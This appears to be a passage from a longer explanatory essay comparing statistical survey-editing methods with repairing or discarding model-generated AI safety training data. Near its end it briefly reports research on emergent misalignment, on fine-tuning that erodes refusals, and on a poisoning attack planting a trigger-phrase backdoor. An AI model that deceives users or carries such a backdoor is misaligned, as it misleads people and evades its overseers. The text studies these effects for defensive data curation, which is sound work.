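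In general, let Aⱼʳ be the set of values that rule r lists for field j. If the computer eliminates field i from a group of rules, the implied rule forbids the combination of

Aᵢ* = ⋃ᵣ Aᵢʳ and Aⱼ* = ⋂ᵣ Aⱼʳ for every other field j,

as long as none of these sets is empty. When Aᵢ* contains every possible value, field i drops out of the rule altogether. Fellegi and Holt prove that repeating this step produces every rule that the original ones imply.

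With the full list of rules, the computer can find the smallest repair by looking for the fewest fields that include at least one from every failed rule. A further proof shows that changing only those fields can satisfy all the rules. The 12-year-old's record fails the rule against married children and the implied rule against child spouses. Age appears in both, so the office can repair the record by changing age alone. Any other repair needs at least two changes.

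### Borrowing the new value

The rules allow any age of 15 or over, so Fellegi and Holt choose one by *donor imputation*, which copies the value from another record that passed. Here the computer would look for a married person who is the spouse of a household head and copy that person's age. If it starts each search at a random place in the file, it will choose each age roughly in proportion to how common it is, as the second criterion requires. Using the average age every time would create an artificial cluster of spouses of the same age in the corrected file.

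When several fields need new values, the computer can fill them one at a time from different donors or take them all from one. Fellegi and Holt favour a single donor, because values from different people may each be common but almost never occur together. Finding one donor who fits everything can take longer, so Statistics Canada's system used separate donors when the search failed.

De Waal describes a method that finds donors before identifying which fields are wrong. It tries values from several donors in the faulty record and keeps the passing version closest to the original. The fields that changed are then treated as the wrong ones. Offices have mainly used this method for demographic data.

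### When more than one answer is wrong

Suppose the 12-year-old is really the head's unmarried child, and someone entered both the marital status and the relationship incorrectly. The smallest repair changes the age, the only one of the three answers that was right. The record now passes every rule, but it has three errors instead of two.

How often the smallest change is the right one depends on the error rate. If each field is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that only the age is wrong is e(1 − e)², and the chance that only the other two are wrong is e²(1 − e). The ratio of the first to the second is (1 − e)/e. With an error rate of 2%, the single error is 49 times as likely as the double one, before considering how common each kind of household is. With an error rate of 40%, it is only 1.5 times as likely. The smallest change is therefore a good guess only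 if errors are rare and unrelated.

Offices can adjust the method by giving each field a *reliability weight*, which is higher for answers they trust more. As de Waal explains, the computer then looks for the repair whose changed fields have the lowest total weight. If age had a weight of 3 and the other two fields had weights of 1 each, changing both of the others would give a total of 2, so the computer would change them and leave the age at 12. But someone has to choose the weights, usually from experience with other surveys, and the same weights then apply to every record.

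Several repairs can also tie for the fewest changes. In another of Fellegi and Holt's examples, the record describes a married male aged 12 with an elementary education who is the wife of the household head. No single change repairs it, but three pairs of changes do: sex and age, age and relationship, or marital status and relationship. To illustrate the next step, the paper supposes that the office changes sex and age, which turns the record into that of a 22-year-old woman. Changing marital status and relationship would have made him the head's unmarried son, which seems at least as believable for a 12-year-old with an elementary education, but the number of changes gives no reason to prefer either repair.

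### Letting the data decide how much to change

Some statisticians now look for the most probable version of a record instead of the one that requires the fewest changes. *Simultaneous Edit-Imputation for Continuous Microdata* (Kim, Cox and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a record that lists a 40-year-old man as pregnant. Changing either the sex or the pregnancy status would repair the record. But pregnancy is fairly uncommon among 40-year-old women, so the person is more likely to be a man who isn't pregnant than a pregnant woman.

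Their method uses Bayesian statistics, which combines what is plausible in advance with what the data show. Let y be the reported record, x the true one, and s a list of which fields are wrong. The method weighs each possible explanation of the record by

p(x, s | y) ∝ p(y | x, s) · p(s | x) · p(x).

The first term is how likely the errors are to produce the reported values, and the middle term is how likely those fields are to be wrong. The last term, p(x), is how common such a person or firm is, and it is zero for any record that breaks a rule. An explanation with two errors can therefore be more likely than an explanation with one if the resulting record is much more common.

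The computer then draws several corrected datasets instead of one. The 40-year-old is a man who isn't pregnant in most of them and a pregnant woman in a few. An analyst who runs the same calculation on all of them can see how much the result depends on the guess. With a single repaired file, the analyst can't see this, because the borrowed values look as certain as the reported ones.

Akande, Barrientos and Reiter (2018) extend the idea to whole households in *Simultaneous Edit and Imputation For Household Data with Structural Zeros*. They imagine a couple with three children listed as biological, aged 6, 8 and 30, where the 30-year-old is older than the household head. Either the age or the relationship could be wrong. They argue that if the form also lists the 30-year-old as black and everyone else as Asian, that person is probably unrelated to the family, and the age may well be right.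 Someone who chose the repair only by counting changes would ignore this evidence from the rest of the household.

Kim and colleagues tested their Bayesian method on artificial business data in which the failing records had 2.8 wrong fields on average. The Fellegi-Holt method changed only 1.7 fields per record, and one of its nine estimated averages was more than three times the true value. The Bayesian method changed 3.8 fields per record, but all its estimated averages were within about 1% of the true values. When a repair changes only one field of a badly damaged record, the new value has to fit with the remaining errors, which can produce a very odd record that still passes validation.

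The test favoured the Bayesian method, because Kim and colleagues generated the data with the same kind of model it uses to fill the gaps. The result is evidence against making the smallest change, but it is little evidence against discarding. Errors in the main test fell at random, and using only the records that passed also gave almost unbiased averages, though somewhat less precise ones.

In a more severe test, Manrique-Vallier and Reiter (2015, *Bayesian Simultaneous Edit and Imputation for Multivariate Categorical Data*) took samples from the 2000 US census and replaced about 40% of all the answers with random wrong ones. About 22% of the records with errors still broke no rule, so the Fellegi-Holt method left them alone. Its estimates had a mean squared error about 20 times larger than estimates from the Bayesian method, which could also change records that passed. Few surveys have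 nearly this many errors, and the random errors were again the kind the Bayesian method assumes.

Manrique-Vallier and Reiter also show that the two approaches can be similar. If an office sets the Bayesian model's prior so that errors are very rare, the model changes a record only on strong evidence, usually a broken rule. For clean data, the Bayesian method is therefore roughly equivalent to making the fewest changes. Much of the disagreement between the approaches depends on how many errors there are, which an office can estimate by checking a sample.

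Kim and colleagues warn that the Bayesian method may pull an unusual but true record towards the typical ones, and they suggest that people review such cases by hand. This weakness matters for safety data because many of the examples a safety dataset needs are unusual.

### What counts as a small change to a text

Generated text has no fields, so a developer has to decide what to count. Counting words is simple but can mislead, since adding "not" to an instruction may reverse it. A developer can also count the parts of an example, such as the prompt, the reply and the label. Fang and colleagues kept the request in the crime novelist's exchange and replaced only the reply, which is a small repair when counted in parts, even though it replaced nearly all the words the model had written.

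Some faults in text are like a wrong survey answer. If a reply gives the wrong dose of a medicine, or a sound refusal is labeled "unsafe", a developer can correct that one item and leave the rest. Fellegi and Holt's argument applies almost unchanged here, because rewriting the whole reply would risk new errors for no benefit.

In other cases the whole text is faulty. When a model agrees to a harmful request, it usually goes on complying in every paragraph, so the errors are neither rare nor independent, as in a census record with most of its answers wrong. Removing the most alarming sentence might get the reply past a classifier, but the rest would still be an attempt to help with the request.

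Safety data can have implied rules too. Suppose a developer is collecting harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and checks that each reply answers the request and contains nothing harmful. If a harmful request gets into the set, every helpful reply fails the check on harm, and every refusal fails the check on answering. The developer could rewrite the reply forever without passing both checks, just as the census office could try every marital status. The fault is in the request, which the developer has to change or move to another part of the dataset.

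A census office can find such a conflict in advance, because its rules are written out and a computer can combine them. A safety classifier's rule is encoded in the model's weights, with no written list of forbidden combinations, so developers usually find a conflict only after several rewrites have failed.

There is no respondent to ask what was wrong with an example, so the people who write the safety policy decide in general what counts as wrong, and a model usually applies the policy to each example. Wu and colleagues found that current safety classifiers are poor at identifying the offending words, so the rewriting model often has to diagnose the problem itself.

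According to De Waal, the Fellegi-Holt method is safe only for random errors and treats every rule as a hard one. A generator, however, tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of prompt, and a classifier's verdict is only a soft rule. Where bad drafts are rare, a developer who repairs everything the classifier flags may mostly be changing good text, so it makes sense to confirm the fault before looking for the smallest repair.

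### Revision on a model's criticism

The best-known use of repair in AI safety is *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They then asked the model to criticise its own reply according to a written principle and to rewrite the reply to remove the harm. They repeated this several times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random from a list of 16 each time, and fine-tuned a model on the revised replies. In a later stage, they trained on a model's preferences between pairs of replies.

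People wrote the principles, a criticism step located the error, and a revision step corrected it. But nothing limited the size of the change, so the model could rewrite the whole reply.

Bai and colleagues found that revised replies were generally less harmful, even though the criticisms behind the revisions were often inaccurate or overstated. With their larger models, asking for a revision without any criticism worked about as well. A model that can rewrite everything may produce a harmless reply even after a poor diagnosis, whereas a survey office that picks the wrong field to correct ends up with a wrong record. The replies also became less helpful as the revisions went on, so the method gave up some usefulness to gain safety.

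The case for small changes is stronger for *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of two replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and developers use them to train a model to write replies like the better one. If the replies differ in length, tone and content, the model may learn to write longer replies when the developer wanted safer ones. Making the better reply a light revision of the worse one removes most of the differences unrelated to safety.

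D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). They had a stronger model minimally revise a weaker model's replies, then trained the weaker model on the resulting pairs. These pairs worked better than the other kinds they tried, including pairs in which the stronger model wrote a completely new reply. They measured general ability, not safety, but the reasoning should carry over, since a pair that differs only in the harmful part makes it clearer what to avoid. The failed reply also stays in the data as the worse half of the pair.

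Developers still use revision, though not always with small changes. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that repairs prompts instead of replies. The researchers wanted harmless requests that sound dangerous, to train models not to refuse them. A generator rewrites a mild request to sound riskier, and a safety classifier has to flag the result. A judge then decides whether the request is really harmful. If it is, the judge explains why in one sentence and the generator tries again.

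The smallest change is hard to use because an edit that satisfies one of the two checks tends to fail the other. One example of a harmful request that Li and colleagues give the judge asks how to convince elderly neighbours that the user's health supplements can guarantee a return on their retirement savings. Changing "can" to "can't" would make the request harmless, but then it would probably no longer sound dangerous enough for the classifier to flag. The generator's instructions discourage small edits, telling it to "reconstruct the text" or try a different approach instead of simply adding or removing elements.

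Li and colleagues had a professional safety reviewer check 200 of the finished prompts, and the reviewer accepted 91%. The other 9% were either truly harmful or too innocent to be useful, although every prompt was supposed to have passed checks for both problems. If the sample is typical, about 108 of the 1,200 prompts in this half of the dataset have one of these problems. Gemini 3.0 Flash both generated and judged the prompts, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

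Models trained on the full dataset of 2,400 examples balanced safety and helpfulness better than models trained on an older dataset of 262,000. But Li and colleagues carefully selected the examples as well as revising them, and they didn't test discarding the prompts that the judge rejected and starting again from new ones.

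## The case for repairing little and correcting the source of errors

Fellegi and Holt wanted to change as little as possible in each faulty record. Leopold Granquist, a statistician at Statistics Sweden, went further and wanted statistical offices to leave many faulty records alone. He thought errors were mainly useful for showing what had gone wrong earlier, in the questionnaire, the interview or the data entry. He argued in *The New View on Editing* (1997) that evaluations showed that more checks, tighter checks and more calls to respondents didn't improve the data enough to justify the cost, although offices had long assumed that these measures would produce better data.

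In an earlier version of the argument, in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Data Editing Workshop and Exposition* (1996), Granquist gave editing three aims: to measure the quality of the data, to find out how to improve the survey, and to tidy up the data. He thought that offices were spending almost everything on tidying up. He accepted that they had to remove answers that were certainly wrong, but he objected mainly to the soft rules, which only mark an answer as suspicious and cause most of the expense.

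Editing took 20% to 40% of a typical survey's budget. In the mainframe era, many records went through the checks three or four times, and a few as many as 18 times. Much of this work had little effect on the estimates. In the evaluations that Granquist reviewed, partly in a 1997 chapter with Kovar, the largest 10% to 15% of changes to economic figures accounted for about 90% of the total change. Making only the largest 5% to 10% of changes brought an estimate within 1% of its final value. Only 20% to 30% of follow-up calls to respondents led to a different answer. Statistics Canada advises survey managers to consider reviewing records selectively, because a few errors often cause most of the change in an estimate.

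De Waal warns that over-editing of this kind can turn into *creative editing*, in which staff change or discard answers that are unlikely but correct. Granquist uses the term for reviewers who adjust answers until they pass the checks. Suppose a builder wins a large contract and its turnover triples. A check flags the figure, and a reviewer with a long list of flags replaces it with last year's. The return now passes, but the published growth is too low. If the original figure had been wrong, the same correction would have hidden that the builder couldn't answer the question.

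A developer who rewrites a flagged reply until it passes can make the same mistake. A correct answer about how much paracetamol is dangerous might set off a safety classifier. A rewrite without the number would pass, but it would leave out what a worried parent needed to know.

### What a year of editing changed

Granquist's chapter in the United Nations handbook relies heavily on a study of the World Fertility Survey, a programme of 42 large surveys in developing countries that aimed for data of the highest quality. Computers listed the contradictions in each record, and someone who knew the survey then consulted the paper questionnaire and wrote a correction. This work delayed each country's results by about a year, and users often waited for results until more than three years after the fieldwork.

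In *The machine editing of large-sample surveys* (1986), Pullum, Harpham and Ozsever compared survey files from six countries before and after editing. They looked at answers to single questions, two-way tables, fertility rates, and regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with several other factors at once. The regressions hardly changed. The differences were almost always smaller than one would expect between two clean samples of the same population.

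The fertility rates, however, were too low in the unedited files, and the researchers traced this error to a feature of one program. Granquist nevertheless summarized the study as showing that machine editing had no effect on the analysis. That overstates the result, because the surveys were conducted largely to measure fertility. But the error still supports his broader argument, because it had a single source, and correcting one source is usually easier than correcting thousands of records.

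The study measured the effect of a third round of checking on fairly clean data, so it isn't evidence that offices can do without checks. Interviewers and their supervisors had already checked the answers in the field, where they could still ask the respondent, and clerks had checked them again before data entry. The researchers also left out records with basic structural faults, which made up 0% to 6.2% of cases in each country. Granquist himself thought that the field checks had probably removed the serious errors. A generator's first drafts have had no such screening, so the result is more relevant to the last filter in a long pipeline than to the first.

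Pullum and colleagues also objected to calling this kind of editing error correction. It makes the answers consistent, but nobody can verify most of them. If a woman of 35 says she is 30 and adjusts her other dates to match, her answers will pass every check. Some users were pleased to receive files without contradictions, but the researchers worried that such careful editing would give them "a false sense of confidence". Granquist was more concerned about the survey's own staff, who may trust their data just because it has passed so many checks.

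Removing checks can even help. In one survey, Statistics Sweden halved the number of error messages by dropping redundant checks and widening the limits of others. Granquist reported that data quality slowly rose because specialists had more time for the real problems.

### Reviewing only the records that matter

If most corrections make no difference, an office needs to identify the important ones before its staff start work. In *selective editing*, the office scores each record by how much an error in it could change the published result, and staff review only the records with high scores. For a published total, a suitable score is

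score = w|y − ŷ| / T̂

where y is the reported value and ŷ is the value that the office expected. The survey weight, w, is the number of firms or people that the record represents, and T̂ is the estimated total. The expected value might be last year's figure adjusted for growth, or the median for similar firms.

Suppose the estimated total turnover is 100,000, in thousands of euros, and three firms report surprising figures:

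| Firm | Weight | Reported | Expected | Weight × gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 20 | 15 | 5 | 200 | 0.2% |
| Builder | 25 | 180 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| Supermarket chain | 1 | 9,600 | 9,000 | 600 | 0.6% |

The builder has the highest score because its gap is fairly large and counts 25 times. The bakery reported three times what the office expected, and the supermarket chain has the largest gap in euros, but both score lower. With a cut-off of 1%, staff would call only the builder, and they would leave the figure unchanged if the builder confirmed it.

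De Waal splits the score into the risk of an error and the influence of the record. The risk is the relative gap, |y − ŷ|/ŷ, and the influence is the expected contribution to the total, wŷ. For the builder, these are 0.8 and 2,500, which multiply to 2,000. Most surveys ask several questions, so the office also has to combine the scores for different answers, for example by adding them or taking the highest. Taking the highest ensures that a record with one serious error gets a high score even if its other answers are good, but staff may have to review more records.

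An office can choose the cut-off using an earlier survey for which it has both the raw and the corrected data. It replaces the top-scoring 5% of raw records with their corrected versions, then the top 10%, and so on, until the total is close enough to the fully corrected total.

Reviewing fewer suspicious responses can save a lot of work. *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* (Ilves and Laitila, 2009) cites a Canadian retail survey whose estimates lost almost no quality when staff contacted only a third of the suspicious firms. Granquist describes an experiment by Engström that used wider limits and a score to cut the manual review of another survey by about 85% without significant harm to the results.

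The weak point of the score is the expected value, because a firm that makes the same mistake every year reports what the office expects and scores near zero. Statisticians at the US Department of Agriculture, whose methods the United Nations handbook describes, therefore also look for figures that change too little. The total weight of hogs a plant slaughters should vary from week to week, so if it barely changes, someone may have copied the previous week's figure.

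### Estimating the errors that remain

Selective editing also leaves an unknown amount of error in the records that nobody reviews. Ilves and Laitila propose checking a random sample of those records, estimating the total error from it, and subtracting that error from the survey's result:

corrected total = Σ wy − Σₛ w(y − z)/π

The first sum covers every record in the survey, using the corrected value instead of y for records that staff have already reviewed. The second sum covers only the random sample, s, where z is the value after checking and π is the record's chance of being sampled. Dividing by π scales up each error to represent the records that nobody checked.

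Suppose the total is 100,000 after staff have dealt with the builder. They then check one in ten of the remaining records, so π is 0.1, and find two errors. One firm, with a weight of 20, reported 15 instead of 5, which contributes 20 × 10 / 0.1, or 2,000. Another, with a weight of 10, reported 30 instead of 36, which contributes 10 × (−6) / 0.1, or −600. The estimated error is 1,400, so the corrected total is 98,600.

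If checking always reveals the true value, this method is right on average over all the samples the office might have drawn, but the result from any one sample can still be wrong. If the first of the two firms had not been in the sample, staff would have raised the total by 600 instead of lowering it by 1,400.

Ilves and Laitila tested the method on an artificial population of 10,000, in which they replaced about 40% of the true values with random ones. In their first test, half the replacements tended to be too low and half too high. Selective editing followed by a random sample gave the right total on average. Selective editing alone was slightly off, nearly always in the same direction, and did worse when the score was a poorer guide to the variable of interest. But its typical error was smaller than the combined method's in all but one comparison, because the combined method subtracts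 an error estimated from a small sample, which adds noise. An office that only wants the closest figure may therefore prefer selective editing alone, but it needs the random sample to find out how much error is left.

### Finding the cause of a rejected example

To apply Granquist's approach, a developer has to record why each generated example failed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed CuratorKIT to do this by default. Each processing step adds an entry to the example's history with the step's name and version, the time, a code that identifies the settings, and any notes. Later steps can't alter earlier entries. CuratorKIT stores a specific reason with each rejected example, such as a score of 0.42 on the comparison with the source passage, and its developers treat it as a bug if any step drops an example without giving a reason. After each run, CuratorKIT reports how many examples each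 stage accepted and rejected.

The developer can see from the log where failures are concentrated, but still has to work out which ones share a cause. Granquist distinguishes between *negligence errors* and *misunderstanding errors*. A negligence error is a slip that probably wouldn't recur if the office repeated the survey. A misunderstanding error affects many records, for example because respondents misread a question or the office trained its interviewers badly. Computer checks mostly catch negligence errors and are poor at finding misunderstanding errors, because a respondent who has misread a question can still answer consistently.

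A developer can tell a one-off slip from a recurring fault by running the prompt again. If one of 20 new drafts fails in the same way, the first failure was probably a slip, and the developer can discard that draft. If 18 of them fail, the fault is more likely to be in the prompt, the generator or the check.

Sometimes the check itself is wrong because it reflects a mistaken idea of what the data should look like. At the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's workshop, Linda Ball of the US Census Bureau pointed out that a failed check often doesn't reveal whether an answer is wrong or merely unexpected. If a statistical office edits every such answer until it passes, it may never learn that its assumptions about the subject were wrong. If most of the rejected replies about violence come from requests for fiction, the developer needs to decide whether violent fiction counts as harmful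 before rewriting any of them.

The developer also needs to keep the original drafts. A log of the repair steps is useful, but it can't replace them. Pullum and colleagues could compare edited and unedited files only because some countries' early raw data was still available. De Waal notes that when staff enter and correct survey data in one step, nobody can later study what the corrections did. A developer who overwrites each failed draft with its repaired version likewise can't study what the repairs did.

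### Reviewing accepted examples as well

Rejected examples don't show what the check missed, so the developer also has to review a random sample of the accepted ones. Suppose a check accepts 8,000 replies and rejects 2,000. Reviewers read 400 of the accepted replies and find 6 unsafe, which suggests about 120 unsafe replies in the accepted set. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 260. They also read 100 of the rejected replies and find 55 sound, which suggests the check wrongly rejected about 1,100.

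The second figure would be a good reason to adjust the check or to add another for borderline cases. The first is harder to act on. A survey office can subtract the estimated error from its total before publishing it, and a developer can correct a reported rate of unsafe replies in the same way. But a model trains on the examples themselves, and the developer can remove only the 6 unsafe replies that the reviewers found. The other 114 or so stay in the dataset because no one has identified them.

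Changing the prompt may prevent such replies in the next batch, but fewer rejections don't always mean better data. De Waal describes a similar problem with electronic questionnaires, which can block inconsistent answers and calculate totals. The answers then break fewer rules but may be no more accurate, because people can be less careful when the software does the sums. If a developer adds the check's criteria to a generator's prompt, the rejection rate may fall because the generator avoids certain words or difficult subjects.

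The developer can guard against this by reviewing a fresh random sample after each change and comparing it with the previous sample. CuratorKIT makes these comparisons easier because it can copy existing settings and change only the ones under test. It can also warn the developer when a category of examples falls short of its target share, such as when a new prompt produces too few examples on a difficult subject.

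### Whether bad examples cancel out

Granquist's advice to leave small errors alone is sound only if their combined effect is small. De Waal explains why this is often true of surveys. Random errors make some answers too high and others too low, so they mostly cancel in the total. A total estimated from a sample also has sampling error, so faulty answers matter little if the error they cause is much smaller.

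If n answers have independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the error in their total has a standard deviation of σ√n, which grows more slowly than the total. With 10,000 answers that average 100 each and a σ of 20, the total is about 1,000,000 and the typical error is 2,000, or 0.2%. But if every answer is 20 too high, the total is 20% too high, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce that percentage.

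The number of bad examples matters less than what they have in common, because each example pushes the model's weights in some direction during training. If 100 bad examples push equally hard, their combined push is about 10 times that of one example when their directions are unrelated, and 100 times when their directions are the same. This is a simplification, since the effect of each example changes as training goes on.

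Faults in training data also don't cancel out. An overstated turnover figure offsets an understated one, but a reply that helps someone build a weapon doesn't offset a reply that refuses to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. A model trained on both may learn to make both mistakes.

Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests that bad examples can reinforce one another. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues first showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code that nobody had asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in unrelated conversations. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code for educational purposes. Wang and colleagues later found that models trained on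 different kinds of bad data converged on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. If this is common, faulty examples on different subjects can push a model towards the same general misalignment.

Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions with no harmful content, and the models' refusals of adversarial prompts fell sharply within five training steps. By the paper's reasoning, safety should hardly have suffered if fine-tuning had changed the weights in directions unrelated to safety training. In other work, changing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect.

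A few bad examples may be enough to make a model less safe. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) fine-tuned several models on 1 to 30 unsafe examples from each of 13 categories. With LoRA, one example per category, or 13 in all, made every model except Gemma 2 significantly less safe. Even 390 examples had little effect with IA3, which trains only a small set of scaling factors, or with DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. The training sets consisted of unsafe examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether 13 would do the same damage among thousands of good ones.

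An experiment by Souly and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), is closer to that situation. They added documents to models' initial training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Unlike ordinary faulty drafts, these documents were a deliberate attack and all taught the same response. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a large amount of good data will always offset the bad.

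A random review can't easily rule out such small numbers. To be 95% sure that fewer than 13 of the 8,000 accepted replies were unsafe, reviewers would have to read about 1,650 of them and find no unsafe ones. Granquist's advice to tolerate small errors is therefore much riskier for safety data, though his advice to trace errors to their source applies well.

Developers can also reduce the damage by stopping fine-tuning early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined saved copies of models from successive stages of fine-tuning. The models mastered the intended task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early often prevented the misalignment without harming performance on the task. In the remaining cases, stopping at 75% to 87% of the way to full performance still produced an aligned model. Stopping early is the kind of upstream correction Granquist favoured, but developers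 need a reliable test for misalignment to know when to stop.

Selective editing is harder to adapt. According to de Waal, it works mainly for business surveys, because firms differ so much in size. People in a household survey count about equally, and so do examples in most training sets. A useful score would have to predict how much each example will change the model's behaviour.

*Follow the Gradient* investigates one way to do this. A gradient describes how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its chance of producing a given text. The researchers compare the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of the harmful replies that misaligned models later gave. If two gradients point the same way, training on the code should also make the harmful reply more likely. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes earlier work that used gradients to find harmful subsets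 of apparently harmless data, which simple similarity measures could not identify. But the developer needs samples of the harmful behaviour to compare against, just as a survey office needs an expected value. A fault that nobody has anticipated could therefore still get a low score.

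## Whether failures differ from successes, and what discarding them loses

Fellegi and Holt objected to dropping faulty records because this relies on the assumption that those records resemble the ones that passed. A developer who keeps the rejected examples can test this assumption by comparing them with the accepted ones. If the two groups differ, discarding the failures changes the dataset's composition as well as its size. This change in composition is *deletion bias*, which can be calculated with a short formula.

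Let f be the share of examples that fail, and let y be any feature of an example, such as its length. The average over all the examples is

ȳ = (1 − f) × ȳ(pass) + f × ȳ(fail)

Discarding the failures leaves only the passing average, so the average shifts by

ȳ(pass) − ȳ = f × [ȳ(pass) − ȳ(fail)]

The formula also works for shares if y is 1 for examples in some group and 0 for the rest.

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 requests with replies, and 8% of them fail. Borderline requests, such as the crime novelist's, make up 60% of the failures but only 10% of the passes. That is 480 of the 800 failures and 920 of the 9,200 passes, so 14% of all the examples are borderline. After the developer discards the failures, the share is 10%. The formula gives the same fall of four percentage points, since 0.08 × (0.10 − 0.60) = −0.04. The developer has lost about a third of the borderline examples but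 less than 4% of the others.

In a dataset of this size, chance alone would typically move a 10% share by about 0.3 percentage points. Generating more drafts would reduce that noise but not the four-point shift.

Discarding failures is harmless if there are very few of them, or if they resemble those that pass in everything that matters for training. For example, if a server fault cuts off replies at random, the developer can safely drop the truncated ones. But if the generator cuts off every reply at 1,000 words, dropping the truncated ones removes the long answers, which may be the answers to complicated questions.

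Discarding failures can remove a whole subject from the dataset even when the failure rate is low. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 drafts are about a rare subject, and the check rejects all of them and nothing else. The failure rate is only 1%, and no subject's share of the dataset changes by more than one percentage point, but the dataset no longer covers the rare subject.

A developer who has already deleted the failures can only calculate a range for the original share of borderline examples. If 8% of all examples failed and 10% of the rest are borderline, the original share was between 9.2%, if none of the failures were borderline, and 17.2%, if all of them were. Adding more borderline examples would restore their number, but the formula also applies within the borderline group. The borderline requests that passed may be milder than those that failed, and copying them wouldn't replace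 the difficult ones.

### Planted errors in a Spanish labour survey

In a chapter of the United Nations handbook, Garcia Rubio and Peirats Cuesta, of Spain's National Statistical Institute, measured the bias caused by deleting records that fail edit rules. They took a file from the Spanish labour force survey, removed every record that broke a rule, and treated the remaining 139,796 records as the truth. They then replaced some of the answers at random and applied the rules again, and 3,216 records (2.3%) failed.

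They compared two ways of handling these records. One was to drop them and let the rest stand for the whole file. The other was to repair them with the institute's own software, which is based on the Fellegi-Holt method of changing as few answers as possible. For each variable, they added up how far the share of each answer was from the truth, in records per 1,000:

distance = Σ |true share − resulting share|

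The results for some of the 19 variables were:

| Variable | After dropping | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational status | 55 | 27 |
| Questions for people without a job | 47 | 1 |
| Questions for people looking for a job | 47 | 0 |
| Age | 31 | 6 |
| Sex | 14 | 2 |
| NOTRAB (a code in the survey) | 11 | 20 |
| Nationality | 0 | 6 |
| Total for all 19 | 252 | 86 |

Dropping 2.3% of the records cut one category of the variable for people without a job from 92 to 74 per 1,000, a loss of about a fifth. It follows that roughly 2,750 of the 3,216 dropped records must have come from this category, although it made up less than a tenth of the file. The rules may catch errors more easily in these records, perhaps because people without a job answer questions that others skip, which gives the rules more answers to compare. The researchers may also have planted more errors there, which their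 procedure allowed. In either case, the failing records aren't necessarily a random sample, even if the errors within each record are random.

The totals exaggerate the advantage of repair because several variables measure much the same thing. The first three in the table account for 149 of the 252 points for dropping, and they probably reflect the loss of many of the same people. Without them, the totals are 103 for dropping and 58 for repair, so repair still does better, but by a smaller margin.

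Repair did worse than dropping on five variables. It raised the share of the rarer nationality code from 1 to 4 per 1,000, while dropping left it unchanged. One NOTRAB answer had a true share of 13 per 1,000, but its share was 8 after dropping and 23 after repair.

To find out why the results differed so much between variables, Garcia Rubio and Peirats Cuesta built an artificial survey with seven questions. They were surprised when repair came out worse on two of the three variables they reported. They then discovered that they had left out two edit rules about which questions a respondent should skip. They restored the rules and ran the experiment again:

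| Variable | Dropping, rules missing | Repair, rules missing | Dropping, rules complete | Repair, rules complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Working or looking for work | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Looking for another job | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Occupation | – | – | 23 | 11 |
| Industry | – | – | 49 | 49 |

The error rates also changed between the two runs, so the missing rules may not explain the whole difference. But the result makes sense, because the repair software uses the rules to decide which answer to change, and when some of them are missing it can change the wrong one. Dropping a record doesn't require deciding which answer is wrong.

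The researchers attribute the remaining differences to *redundancy*, the extent to which some answers in a record can be worked out from others. Whether a person works determines which questions come next, so a wrong answer to that question conflicts with much of the questionnaire. In the second run, they planted 6,504 errors in this variable, and the software made 6,495 changes to it. Industry is related only to occupation and to whether the person has a job. They planted 6,620 errors in industry, and the software made 1,832 changes to it, some of which may have replaced correct answers. When occupation and industry conflict, the rule doesn't show which is wrong.

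A flagged exchange with a chatbot has the same difficulty. The verdict shows that something is wrong with the combination of request and reply, but often not whether the request belongs in the dataset. The safety policy largely determines what the reply should do once a developer is sure that the request is harmful, but it helps much less when the request is borderline.

The experiment was favourable to repair in two ways. All the planted errors were random, so it didn't test repair on consistent errors, such as those of a respondent who misunderstands a question or a generator that keeps making the same mistake. The researchers also began by removing every record that broke a rule, so the software had no unusual but true records to change by mistake. Safety classifiers flag many sound replies, so a developer who repairs every flagged reply doesn't have this second advantage.

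### Hard problems fail more often

Deletion bias is easy to see in generated maths and programming data, because developers can rank the problems by difficulty and check the answers fairly reliably. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a popular dataset of model-written solutions to competition problems. Its developers had sampled the same number of answers for each problem and discarded the wrong ones. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set, but 51.1% of those problems were left with no generated solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the accepted solutions.

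Discarding wrong answers can do more harm than keeping them if it also removes hard problems. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 445,618 solutions to programming contest problems and ran the problems' tests on them. They fine-tuned copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on different subsets of these solutions. The copy trained on 151,251 solutions that passed the tests solved 47.0% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A copy trained on the same number of solutions that failed every test solved 52.3%, and one trained on all the solutions solved 54.1%.

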